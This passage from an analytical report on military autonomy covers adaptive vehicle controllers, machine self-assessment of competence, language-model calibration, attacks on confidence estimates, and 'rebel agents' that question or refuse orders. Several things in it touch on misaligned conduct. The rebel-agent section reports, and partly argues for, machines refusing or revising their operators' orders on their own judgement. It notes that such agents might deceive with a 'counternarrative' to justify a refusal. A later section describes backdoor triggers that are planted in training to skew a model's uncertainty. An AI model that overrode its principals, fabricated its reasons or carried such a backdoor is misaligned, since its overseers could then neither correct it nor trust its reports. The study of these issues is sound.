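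These figures make the controller look better than it is. In runs without it, the researchers compared the robot's motion with the driver's joystick commands, but in runs with it they used an easier target, a path that the planning software had already adapted to what the robot could do. The robot also went through the chicane about 2.5 times more slowly with the controller, because the software prioritized safety over speed. Giving up speed for safety makes sense on a test range, but it might not for a vehicle under fire.

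A laboratory test by the same team gives a fairer comparison. The robot drove figures of eight while software repeatedly cut the speed of its right track by 70 per cent. On average, a conventional controller strayed from the path by 10.2 centimetres, the adaptive one by 7.9, and a version that also used camera images of the ground by 7.0. Adapting to the damage therefore removed roughly a quarter of the error, a modest gain.

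DARPA's own, more enthusiastic account, *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024), reported that one robot, after high winds had damaged its treads, used its body as a sail to help it up a slope. The researchers considered this a pleasant surprise. The maneuver also shows why such systems are hard to approve, since a tester has to ask what else the controller might do that nobody planned.

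### The boat trials

Ships were a natural second subject because the solicitation's main cautionary example was the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. When a hull passes close to a bank, the water between them speeds up and its pressure drops, which pulls the ship toward the bank. Corrections that work in open water can then make the problem worse.

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked on this problem with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2023) introduced the system, called FALCON, as a small "seedling" project supporting LINC. The team later laid out a virtual canal on the Charles River in Boston and sent a small uncrewed boat through it. They simulated the pull of the banks, disabled a thruster and raised a sail to catch the wind, all at once. Aurora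 reported that a conventional controller failed and the adaptive one quickly recovered.

In late 2025 the team ran a test closer to naval work, in which a 1.5-metre boat had to hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. According to Aurora Flight Sciences, a human operator kept the small boat in the safe zone 63 per cent of the time. This rose to 82 per cent when the software assisted, and to 94 per cent when the software steered and the operator only set the speed and position. After a hazard, the boat returned to safety 34 per cent faster with assistance and 61 per cent faster with the software steering, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs*.

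Time outside the safe zone therefore fell from 37 per cent to 6, but this demonstration can't show how much of the gain came from the self-model, because an ordinary autopilot might also have beaten a person with a joystick. The canal test was better because it compared two automatic controllers, though Aurora described the outcome without figures.

Another LINC team, from Purdue University and the defence company Saab, deliberately degraded one of its boat's motors, and the boat still docked. Purdue University's *Purdue and Saab collaborate on autonomous marine vehicles* mentions another feature, which adjusts any unsafe steering or speed command, even one from a human operator. Once a vehicle recalculates its own limits, someone has to decide whether those limits are binding or advisory. A captain needs a way to override them in an emergency, such as when avoiding a missile means scraping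 a quay.

### Learning in advance or learning on the spot

Roboticists had built machines that learned models of their own bodies well before LINC. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson published work on a four-legged robot that didn't start with a description of its own layout. Its software kept several candidate models and chose movements for which the models predicted different results, so that each movement ruled some of them out. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the software revised the model and found a new way to walk. NASA and the US National Science Foundation funded that work. DARPA funded a 2019 study by Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson, in which a robot arm made about 1,000 random movements, learned a model of itself from the results, and used it to pick up objects. After the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the arm learned its new shape from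 fresh data.

A damaged aircraft has no time to try a thousand random movements, so some researchers do most of the work beforehand. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a robot a map of many possible behaviours and how well each should work. After an injury, the robot tried the promising ones and updated the map as it went. The method worked for five kinds of injury to a legged robot and 14 ways of breaking the joints of an arm. However, *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* points out that such methods often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation that engineers ran before the damage.

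Research on a "self-aware aerospace vehicle", which the US Air Force's basic research office funded in the 2010s, applied a similar idea to wings. Engineers would use detailed simulations to build a library of damage cases, each with the strains it would cause and the manoeuvres the wing could still withstand. In flight, the aircraft would match the readings from its strain sensors to the library and restrict its manoeuvres accordingly. Looking up an answer is much quicker than calculating one, and testers can inspect the library before the aircraft flies. But if the wing suffers damage that nobody simulated, the software may select the closest match, which could allow a turn that breaks the wing.

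LINC started from the opposite assumption. DARPA wrote that exhaustive training in advance was "not a useful solution", because the changes are by definition unanticipated. But it allowed teams to start from pre-trained networks, which looks sensible for aircraft, since a rough answer from a library could keep the aircraft in the air while the software learns a better one.

### The fixed model that saves pilots

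The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which flies on the F-16 and F-35 fighters, has a service record that no robot trial can match. It is designed to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground while unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The software continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the predicted path would only just clear the ground, the software takes control and pulls up.

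Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The figures probably differ because one count is older.

Auto GCAS has a self-model by the definition used here, because predicting a pull-up requires a model of what the aircraft can do. It doesn't need to learn a new model in flight, because Lockheed Martin built it to save undamaged aircraft, whose performance engineers already know. The same model could be dangerous in a damaged jet. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second loses roughly 300 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up. If damage limited it to 3 g, it would lose nearly 600 metres, and a system that still assumed 5 g would start to pull up too late.

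Two other design choices helped make Auto GCAS acceptable to pilots. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Pilots can also override it, as Defence Blog noted. It would be harder to make an adaptive system activate only when necessary, because the moment at which it took over would change each time its model of the aircraft changed.

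### When the body model is wrong

The residual shows that the prediction and the reading differ, but not which one is wrong. Suppose a drone's roll gyroscope sticks at zero. The autopilot commands a roll of 20 degrees a second and the drone rolls at that rate, but the reading stays at zero, so the residual is −20. A jammed wing control surface would produce the same residual. If the software attributes the residual to the wing, it will command more and more roll until a sound aircraft turns upside down. In its solicitation, DARPA warned of this danger in an older method called model reference adaptive control, which can't distinguish a fault in the system from a fault in a sensor and may damage the machine as a result.

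Other sensors can resolve this if they work independently. A camera image of the horizon tilting would show that the drone is rolling and the gyroscope is wrong. But one patch of ice or one failed power supply can disable several sensors together. Data from working sensors can also be misinterpreted. On the wedge course at Sandia, the unassisted robot seemed to lurch between speeds, but Lupu and colleagues traced the spikes to software that misread the jolts when the robot bounced.

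An enemy could exploit the same weakness without access to the truck's software. Suppose a truck measures its speed by satellite, and false signals make the speed appear 10 per cent too low. The software registers this as wheel slip and commands 11 per cent more speed to compensate. If the enemy introduces the error gradually, no single residual is large enough to cause alarm, and the truck ends up with a false model of a sound drivetrain. Engineers could limit how far the model can change, but a limit of 10 per cent would also stop the robot in the earlier example from learning that one track had lost 70 per cent of its speed. As with false positions, it is probably better to check a large change against internal sensors, such as gyroscopes and wheel counters, before accepting it.

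Certification is the remaining difficulty. Under the Pentagon's rules a changed weapon may need retesting, and an adaptive controller changes all the time. The seriousness of the problem depends on the design. In the camera-based version of the Caltech controller, a neural network with more than 40,000 internal weights stays fixed after training and only the four numbers adapt, so testers can try them across their whole range. Lupu and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks quickly to within a fixed bound, provided that the disturbances the model can't represent are bounded too. By contrast, DARPA suggested in its solicitation that competing networks could generate and discard whole models of the vehicle during a mission. That might cope with stranger damage, but testers couldn't check those models before the mission.

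A vehicle can also allow for errors in its model by keeping a safety margin. Wei, Gan and Burdick (2024), in *A Safety-Critical Framework for UGVs in Complex Environments*, set the margin with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method takes the model's past prediction errors and finds a bound that a chosen share of them stay within. With 99 recorded errors, for example, the next one has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. The software then calculates how far such errors could push the vehicle off its path, and keeps the vehicle at least that far from obstacles. Wei, Gan and Burdick tested this on a robot with and without its flippers, on rubber and on foam. But the 95 per cent figure holds only if the next error arises in the same conditions as the recorded ones. If the robot loses a track, those conditions change, and its margin is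 unreliable until it has recorded new errors.

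## Estimates of the machine's own competence

A drone with an accurate model of its wings and motors may still mistake a bus for a military truck, and its flight controls wouldn't reveal the error. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, now complete, tried to forecast such failures. *CAML*, the agency's summary, lists information that learning systems couldn't give their users, including how complete their training was and how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager who presented CAML in DARPA's announcement, wanted operators to be able to decide when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which machine to send.

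The programme had three research areas. The first, self-knowledge of experiences, was meant to give a system a memory of the conditions it had met. The second, task strategies, was meant to sort the system's behaviour into general patterns and identify what triggers each. The third, competency-aware learning, was meant to combine the first two and express the result in statements people can understand. The programme planned three years of research, followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, four companies shared $20.9 million: Raytheon BBN ($6 million), Teledyne ($5.4 million), BAE Systems ($4.9 million) and SRI International ($4.7 million).

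### What the CAML teams built

BAE Systems designed MindfuL, a program that audits a learning system from outside. It compares the system's current environment with records of past ones. One sample message reports that the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy in similar conditions, and recommends manual override. The first release was simpler and detected when the system had entered an environment it had no training for.

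*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a test of BAE's approach on a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and its internal activity. For example, if a pattern of activity that normally appears only in sunshine appears at night, the network is probably processing the image incorrectly.

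CAML judged such systems on four measures. The BAE software identified more than 95 per cent of the conditions that mattered (coverage) and predicted the network's activity pattern correctly 90 per cent of the time (correctness). Its forecasts of performance scored 80 per cent with a simple summary of the conditions and 99 per cent with the full set (fidelity). The measure an operator would care about most is reliability, which is how often the machine meets the operator's requirement, such as detecting 99 per cent of obstacles in time on sunny days. Planer and Sierchio give no figure for it.

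The 99 per cent fidelity figure may also overstate how well the software predicts the network's success. It comes from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the network succeeds 99 times in 100 and the software forecasts 99 per cent every time, the Brier score is about 0.01. Fidelity would then be 99 per cent if, as seems likely, it is one minus the Brier score, even though the software hasn't distinguished easy images from hard ones. Planer and Sierchio don't report how often the network succeeded. They also measured its competence on the training images, so their results are weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

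Raytheon planned to have its system learn by playing a game repeatedly, given only its possible choices and the goal, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon working on Competency Aware Machine Learning*. At SRI, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio looked for signs of competence in the behaviour of programs that learn by trial and reward (*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A later version, *IxDRL* (2023), uses seven measures, including how risky and how familiar a situation is. When the researchers grouped recordings of play by these measures alone, they found distinct kinds of behaviour under different conditions. That would help an engineer find where a program struggles, but it doesn't give an operator a probability of success.

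### Factorized machine self-confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more explicit method, which splits a machine's confidence into five factors. The group is based mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder and had some DARPA funding. The paper's running example is an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it, essentially the same problem a military supply convoy faces.

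| Factor | Question it answers for the truck | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the order into the right task? | No settled method |
| Model and data validity | Do the roads and the gang behave as the model predicts? | Compare predictions with events |
| Solver quality | Is the route planner good enough for this map? | Compare it with a stronger planner |
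| Expected outcome | Is a good result likely, even with a good plan? | Simulate the mission many times |
| Past experience | How did similar missions go? | No settled method |

Israelsen and colleagues give working formulas for only two of these, expected outcome and solver quality. To assess the outcome, someone first sets a standard, such as arriving by noon. The software simulates the mission many times and calculates

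C = (U − L) / (U + L)

Here U is the average amount by which the simulated missions beat the standard, counting those that miss it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting those that meet the standard as zero. The result, C, runs from −1 (certain to fall short) to +1 (certain to beat the standard). If 80 of 100 simulated trucks arrive 10 minutes early and 20 arrive 20 minutes late, U is 8, L is 4 and C is 0.33.

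C reduces many possible outcomes to one number. Suppose a mission earns points, and a drone beats the standard by 8 points in 998 of 1,000 simulations but falls 2,000 points short in the other two because it hits a school. U is again about 8 and L is 4, so C is still 0.33. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a middling score can hide a rare disaster, and they suggest reporting different kinds of outcome separately, which seems essential for weapons.

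Solver quality matters because a truck's computer can't examine every route. The method compares the results of the truck's planner with those of a trusted planner that has more time and computing power. Since the trusted planner can't run on board, a neural network predicts how well that planner would have done. The researchers trained this network on 341 random road maps. A score of 1 means the two planners are equally good, and a score of 0 means the truck's planner is far worse.

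On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead, but a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the seven- and ten-move planners looked far enough ahead to detect danger and hesitate, but not far enough to find a way past it.

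The factors also depend on each other. In one test, the truck had a fairly easy map, but its planner had not finished working out a route, so the outcome score fell to −1. That forecast was right, but an operator who saw only the score would have blamed the map and cancelled a mission that a few more seconds of computing could have saved.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) added a version of the model validity factor that works during a mission. The robot predicts its next position or speed as a range of probabilities, then adds up the probabilities of all the values less likely than the one it measures. If a drone's model predicts a speed of 20 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 2, and the drone measures 14, the sum is about 0.003. A very low sum means that the world no longer matches the model, so the robot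 runs its simulations again and sends the operator a new estimate. This avoids constant simulation, which takes a lot of computation, while still catching changes that make the first estimate out of date.

The same paper's printed formula for confidence omits a logarithm that Israelsen and colleagues include. As printed, the formula can never give a value below 0.5, which the robot labels "fair". This is probably a misprint and not what the robot ran, but a supplier who copied it would build a machine that could never report bad confidence.

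All these scores depend on the machine's own model of its task. If the model omits the possibility that fog makes a bus look like a truck, the score won't account for it, even after 10,000 simulations.

### MUSE: choosing plans by forecast success

The methods above give a person an estimate of the machine's competence. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024), from HRL Laboratories in California, describes agents that use such estimates themselves. A MUSE agent predicts whether its plan will work, looks for a plan it predicts is more likely to work, acts, and then learns from the result.

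They built one version for a simulated robot arm. It starts from Dreamer-v3, an existing program that learns to predict what its actions will do, and adds a small network that estimates the chance of finishing within each fifth of the time allowed. Before each action, the agent simulates ten steps and adjusts its internal state s at each one:

s ← s + 0.02 × ∇(ψ₁ + ψ₂ + ψ₃ + ψ₄ + ψ₅)

The five ψ terms estimate the chances of success, and ∇ gives the direction in which their sum rises fastest. The agent therefore moves toward a state where it forecasts success, and takes the action its ordinary policy would choose there.

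After training on ten tasks, such as opening a door, two agents, MUSE and Dreamer-v3, had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones. MUSE solved seven and Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's forecasts of its own success were 92 per cent accurate, against 39 per cent for Dreamer-v3, but the comparison is unfair because Dreamer-v3 doesn't forecast success. Valiente and Pilly instead counted the upper half of its internal value estimates as forecasts of success, a rule that can't be right much more than half the time for a program that nearly always fails.

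The other version uses a language model, Mistral-7B, to do household tasks in a text game. At each step the model writes five possible continuations, a separate network scores each one, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring continuation. In one game the agent had just found a bowl. A continuation that took it to the sink to wash the bowl scored 0.87, while two that picked up the bowl again scored about 0.63. An agent without the scoring network went back for a bowl it already had and never recovered.

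On 134 new tasks, this version of MUSE succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent after five practice attempts at each. The best rival reached 45 and 51 per cent. It is less clear how much of this lead came from self-assessment. Before practice, the agent was already far ahead of its rivals, although its forecasts were only 60 per cent accurate. Always predicting success would probably have been more accurate. Its other training, which included imitation of successful attempts, may explain much of the lead. After practice, the agent scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 93 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that its forecasts were informative by then, though it measures ranking, not calibration.

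Choosing the plan with the highest forecast also tends to make that forecast too high. Suppose five plans each have a true 60 per cent chance of success, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 72 per cent. The problem is worse in the robot-arm version, because it searches directly for states that its forecasting network scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A military user should therefore show the operator a figure from a separate estimate that was not used to choose the plan.

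### When the fog is unfamiliar

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 target identifications in familiar weather, and 100 are wrong. It refers the 150 in which it has least confidence to a person. Those 150 include 70 of the errors, so 30 remain among the 850 that it accepts, and the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The person must also check 80 correct identifications, but for many uses that would be a worthwhile trade-off. However, a distribution shift, such as a change to unfamiliar weather, can make even a useful competence estimate badly wrong.

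The drone then flies into a type of fog that was not in its training data. Of its next 1,000 identifications, 400 are wrong. The drone declines 200, including 120 of the wrong ones, which leaves 280 errors among the 800 it accepts, a rate of 35 per cent. The display still shows 3.5 per cent because that figure came from the earlier conditions. A commander may cite the outdated figure to justify a strike.

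The operator does get a hint, because the drone declines 20 per cent of cases instead of 15. Over 1,000 identifications, that rise is far too large to be chance, but on a flight with 20 vehicles it means four refusals instead of three, which nobody would notice. A headquarters that pooled the refusals of 50 drones in the same valley could detect the change within a day.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted images and other data by increasing degrees and compared several methods of estimating classifiers' confidence. Calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set, and methods that were well calibrated on familiar data were not always well calibrated on altered data. Averaging several separately trained networks stayed best calibrated, but it also got worse as the data changed.

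In 2019 DARPA announced a second programme, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), on the underlying problem of detecting that conditions have changed. Ted Senator, the programme manager, compared the task to playing chess when somebody changes the rules halfway through. Some teams invented changes, and others built agents that had to detect and adapt to them without having seen them before. The test beds included Monopoly, a Minecraft-like world and a version of Angry Birds. One agent, HYDRA, compared its model's predictions with what happened. When the two differed too much, it searched for a small correction to the model, such as a different strength of gravity, that would explain the difference.

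This applies the LINC vehicles' residual method to the rules of a game, and it works if the agent soon sees the results of its actions. The agent can detect a change in gravity as soon as a bird lands in the wrong place. But a drone that attacks a bus it has identified as a truck may get no correction until someone inspects the wreck, so SAIL-ON's successes in games don't transfer easily to targeting.

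False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that 20 missions in 1,000 meet unfamiliar conditions, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary missions. The detector will give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Crews who find that nearly three warnings in four are wrong will soon ignore them.

### What operators do with the number

Accurate confidence reports can improve people's decisions. In one experiment that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people looked at maps of the doughnut problem and decided whether to authorise each delivery. The penalty was large if the gang caught the truck and small if they cancelled. People who received both the outcome and solver scores completed significantly more deliveries than those who got one score or none, but their trust in the truck rose only slightly. The reports seem to have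 helped them choose between missions without making them much more trusting in general.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested what happens when the reports are wrong. They asked 155 people to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, by driving it themselves or letting it drive. Before some runs, the robot rated its own chances on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The rating came from 100 simulations of the task for some participants and was random for others, who were not told this.

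Genuine ratings led to significantly fewer failures than no rating, though people also abandoned more runs. But participants tended to follow the rating whether or not it was accurate, taking the controls after a low one and letting the robot drive after a high one. This is a new form of automation bias, in which people too readily accept the machine's rating of its own competence rather than its answer. Conlon and colleagues didn't test whether random ratings caused more failures than no rating, so the size of the harm is unknown. The participants were online workers playing short games, not soldiers who had used the robot for months and seen its ratings fail.

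Research with professionals gives some grounds for optimism. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who were shown a continually updated level of confidence in the aid had fewer stalls caused by ice. However, the pilots could feel how the aircraft responded and drop the aid's advice if it didn't work. A person approving targets on a screen seldom has such a check.

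Without such a check, a good confidence figure may change how much people trust a model without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence made them rely on it more when it was confident and less when it was not, but their joint accuracy didn't improve. The people knew little that the model didn't, so they couldn't make better predictions when its confidence was low. The same problem arises when a drone refers a blurred image to an operator who sees only that image. The referral helps only if the operator has another source, such as a second camera or a patrol nearby.

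In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to AI advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off as knowledge increased. A short course on a new confidence display might therefore do harm if it made operators just familiar enough with the display to trust it. A better course would include cases where the display is wrong.

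### How well calibrated language models are

The same question arises in headquarters, where staff may ask a language model how likely a plan is to work. Models already judge their own abilities in war games, as they did before choosing their moves in Kenneth Payne's 2026 crisis simulation. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such judgements are somewhat informative but usually too optimistic.

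Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail. During long, multi-step tasks, several models became more overconfident as they went on. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. These results make a model's ranking of three plans more useful to a staff officer than the percentage confidence it gives for any of them.

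Models can greatly overestimate their own competence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al., 2026) found that some coding agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work, instead of asking whether the work was right, gave the best calibration. A military user could easily adopt this by having one model propose a plan and another search for reasons it would fail. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may be better calibrated. An armed force would still have to measure calibration on its own tasks, because good calibration on code or trivia doesn't guarantee good calibration on satellite images.

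Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 90 per cent, an error loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. The same rule would suit a target recogniser. To set the threshold, its developers would have to state how many military trucks they would accept missing to avoid hitting one civilian bus.

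People also infer a model's confidence from how it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence without making the answers more accurate. Users overestimated accuracy by less when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. So a headquarters system that displays a calibrated confidence of 60 per cent beside three confidently worded paragraphs may still leave its reader too confident.

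### Attacks on confidence

An enemy can induce false confidence, at least in the laboratory. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to images that left a classifier's answers unchanged but raised its confidence in wrong answers and lowered its confidence in right ones. Such an attack would defeat the scheme in the fog example, because the drone would decline its correct identifications and accept its errors. The attack is also hard to detect, because a test of accuracy would not reveal it.

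Language models have a similar weakness. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) showed that altered prompts could seriously distort models' stated confidence and often changed their answers. *Uncertainty Is Fragile* (Zeng et al., 2024) showed that a hidden trigger planted during training could change a model's uncertainty without changing its answer. A supplier or an intruder with access to the training process could plant such a trigger long before a war, and ordinary use would not expose it.

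These attacks require control over the exact digital input or the training, which an enemy in the field may not have. Simpler methods may work against a system that relies on its record in similar conditions. If an enemy mounts panels on buses to make them look like trucks, the weather, light and terrain all still match past successes, so an audit of the environment would show nothing unusual and result in high confidence. A thermal imager might still expose the panels.

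The enemy can also lower a machine's confidence in its identifications. If a drone attacks only when its estimated accuracy is above 80 per cent, smoke that lowers the estimate to 75 per cent protects every truck in a convoy, even if the drone could still identify most of them correctly. Commanders who lose several targets this way will be tempted to lower the threshold. If they do, the drone will accept identifications that it would previously have referred to a person.

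## Machines that can question or refuse an order

A commander can overrule a low competence estimate by lowering the threshold, because the estimate affects only how a drone carries out its orders. Some software can also reconsider the orders themselves. Such software grew largely out of research on metacognition, because a program that can work out why its plan keeps failing may find that the problem is its goal, which in an armed force usually comes from a superior.

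### How a program monitors its own reasoning

Michael Cox and colleagues published the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA) in 2016, and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research helped to fund it. MIDCA runs two cycles. The lower cycle deals with the world in what Nolte and colleagues describe as six phases, in which the program perceives, interprets what it perceives, evaluates its progress, chooses a goal, plans and acts. The upper cycle applies similar phases to the lower one, starting with a record of the lower cycle's reasoning and ending with changes to it. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) names the explicit separation of the two cycles as one of MIDCA's main benefits.

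Suppose the drone following a convoy has two rules. If it loses sight of the trucks, it flies toward them, and if it loses its radio link, it flies back until the link returns. The convoy enters a valley where the drone, at its usual height, cannot see the trucks and keep its link at the same time. The drone flies forward, loses the link, turns back, loses the trucks and turns forward again. Each plan is correct for the drone's goal at that moment, so checking each plan reveals no fault. The fault appears only in the record of the drone's reasoning, which shows that it changed its goal 12 times in six minutes.

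MIDCA's upper cycle would handle this in four steps. It records each goal and what triggered it. It compares the record with an expectation, for instance that a goal should last until the drone achieves it or finds it impossible. It looks for an explanation and finds that each rule keeps triggering the other. Then it changes either the method or the goal. A new method might be a planner that handles both goals together and sends the drone higher, where it can see the trucks and keep the link. If that fails, the program can drop one of the goals.

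The program looks for anomalies in two ways. A statistical method detects when a pattern has departed from normal but doesn't identify the cause. A slower method uses stored knowledge to build an explanation and can suggest a repair. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) also distinguishes two uses of the upper cycle. Explanatory metacognition diagnoses a failure that has already happened. Anticipatory metacognition reviews goals that the program suspended because it couldn't achieve them, such as following the convoy into the valley, and checks whether they have become possible.

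The last of the four steps makes the loop powerful. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that monitoring has consequences in MIDCA because the monitor controls the method of reasoning. A log or guardrail lacks that control unless its diagnosis can select a different method while the program is running.

According to *Anticipatory Thinking*, as of 2019 researchers had used MIDCA's upper cycle to detect discrepancies in its reasoning, but not to explain them or to form new goals in response. Those two steps are the least developed part of the loop, and they matter most for refusing orders.

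### From changing a goal to rejecting one

Goal reasoning is the study of programs that can choose or change their own goals. An ordinary planner looks for a way to achieve the goal it is given. A goal-reasoning program also checks whether that goal still makes sense, and can replace it with one of its own. The drone over the valley, for example, might replace its assigned goal of "follow the convoy" with "wait at the valley's exit".

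Designers choose how easily a program gives up a goal. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* describes an older family of programs, called belief-desire-intention agents, that keep a goal until a commitment strategy lets them drop it. Under blind commitment, a drone ordered to follow a convoy of trucks continues until it believes the task is complete. A single-minded drone also stops if it concludes that the task is impossible. An open-minded drone stops in both of those cases and also if the task has lost its purpose, for example because the trucks turn out to be ambulances. These strategies are meant to keep a program from drifting between goals or reconsidering them endlessly, but in a weapon they also determine how much discretion the machine has over its orders.

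Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory called programs that use such discretion against their instructions "rebel agents". In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman argued that science fiction had given the idea an unfairly bad name, and that protest, objection and rejection can support safety and ethics in machines as they do in people. A rebel agent needn't be hostile to its operator. It may reject an instruction, revise it or carry it out under protest. Any program that takes goals from several people also needs some way to handle conflicting goals.

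Armed forces also have a practical reason to want machines that can refuse orders. *The Ideal Rebellion*, by Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, says that the ability to rebel is important when an agent's information or motivations differ from those of its teammates or supervisor. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a truck at 14:00 on the basis of a photograph from 13:40. At 14:02 the drone's camera shows children climbing into the back. The officer would cancel the strike if the video reached headquarters, but the link is down. A drone that holds fire would be disobeying the order but probably doing what the officer would want.

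The case is harder when the drone's motivations differ from the officer's. If the drone has the same information as the officer and still refuses the order, the disagreement is about what matters, and there is no reason to expect the officer to agree later. The Navy researchers' argument is much weaker here than when the drone has information the officer lacks, which is where it is strongest.

Coman and Aha (2018) also wrote in *AI Rebel Agents* that a rebel agent should consider how people will react, because a refusal affects trust between teammates. The agent may also have "counternarrative intelligence", the ability to produce an alternative account of events that supports or justifies its refusal. They noted that it could use this ability sincerely or deceptively. If a drone reports that it turned back because of a cracked wing, an officer therefore needs a way to check the wing.

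The Navy employed Aha and hosted Coman as a postdoctoral fellow, so it funded their work more directly than it would have through a university grant. But the two said they meant to start a discussion, and their work is not evidence that the Navy wanted ships or aircraft that disobey.

### Robots that decline directives

A small humanoid robot at Tufts University has declined instructions. *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, by Briggs and Scheutz, describes the procedure that let it refuse and explain why. The Office of Naval Research also supported the Tufts group's research on moral competence in robots.

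The procedure uses felicity conditions, a term from linguistics for the circumstances that must hold for a request to work as a request. EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans* explains that these conditions go beyond knowing what the words mean. Before it acts, the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now, given its other tasks. It then checks whether the speaker's role obliges it to comply and whether complying would break a rule.

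In one demonstration, the robot stood on a table and a person told it to walk forward. It replied that there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge and into the person's hands. In another demonstration, the robot faced an obstacle and refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker did not have the authority to order it.

Most of these checks need a self-model. The first two use a model of the robot's abilities and body, the third a model of its current goals, and the fourth a model of its place in a hierarchy. Together they give one workable meaning to the "chain of command" that the White House told the Pentagon's AI systems to respect, because a drone could accept a change of target from its own squadron and reject the same message from anyone else. Only the last check concerns ethics, so a force that did not want a machine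 with moral judgement could use just the other four.

The table demonstration also shows a weakness, because the robot accepted the promise without any way to verify it. An enemy who gained access to a drone's command channel could falsely report that an area was clear of civilians. A military version would have to require evidence before accepting new information from an operator, at least when its own sensor data contradicts it.

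IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* noted that the robot reverses the priority of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, since it ignores an order if obeying would damage it. That priority suits an expensive robot on a table, but it would make a loitering munition useless, because the munition has to destroy itself to do its job.

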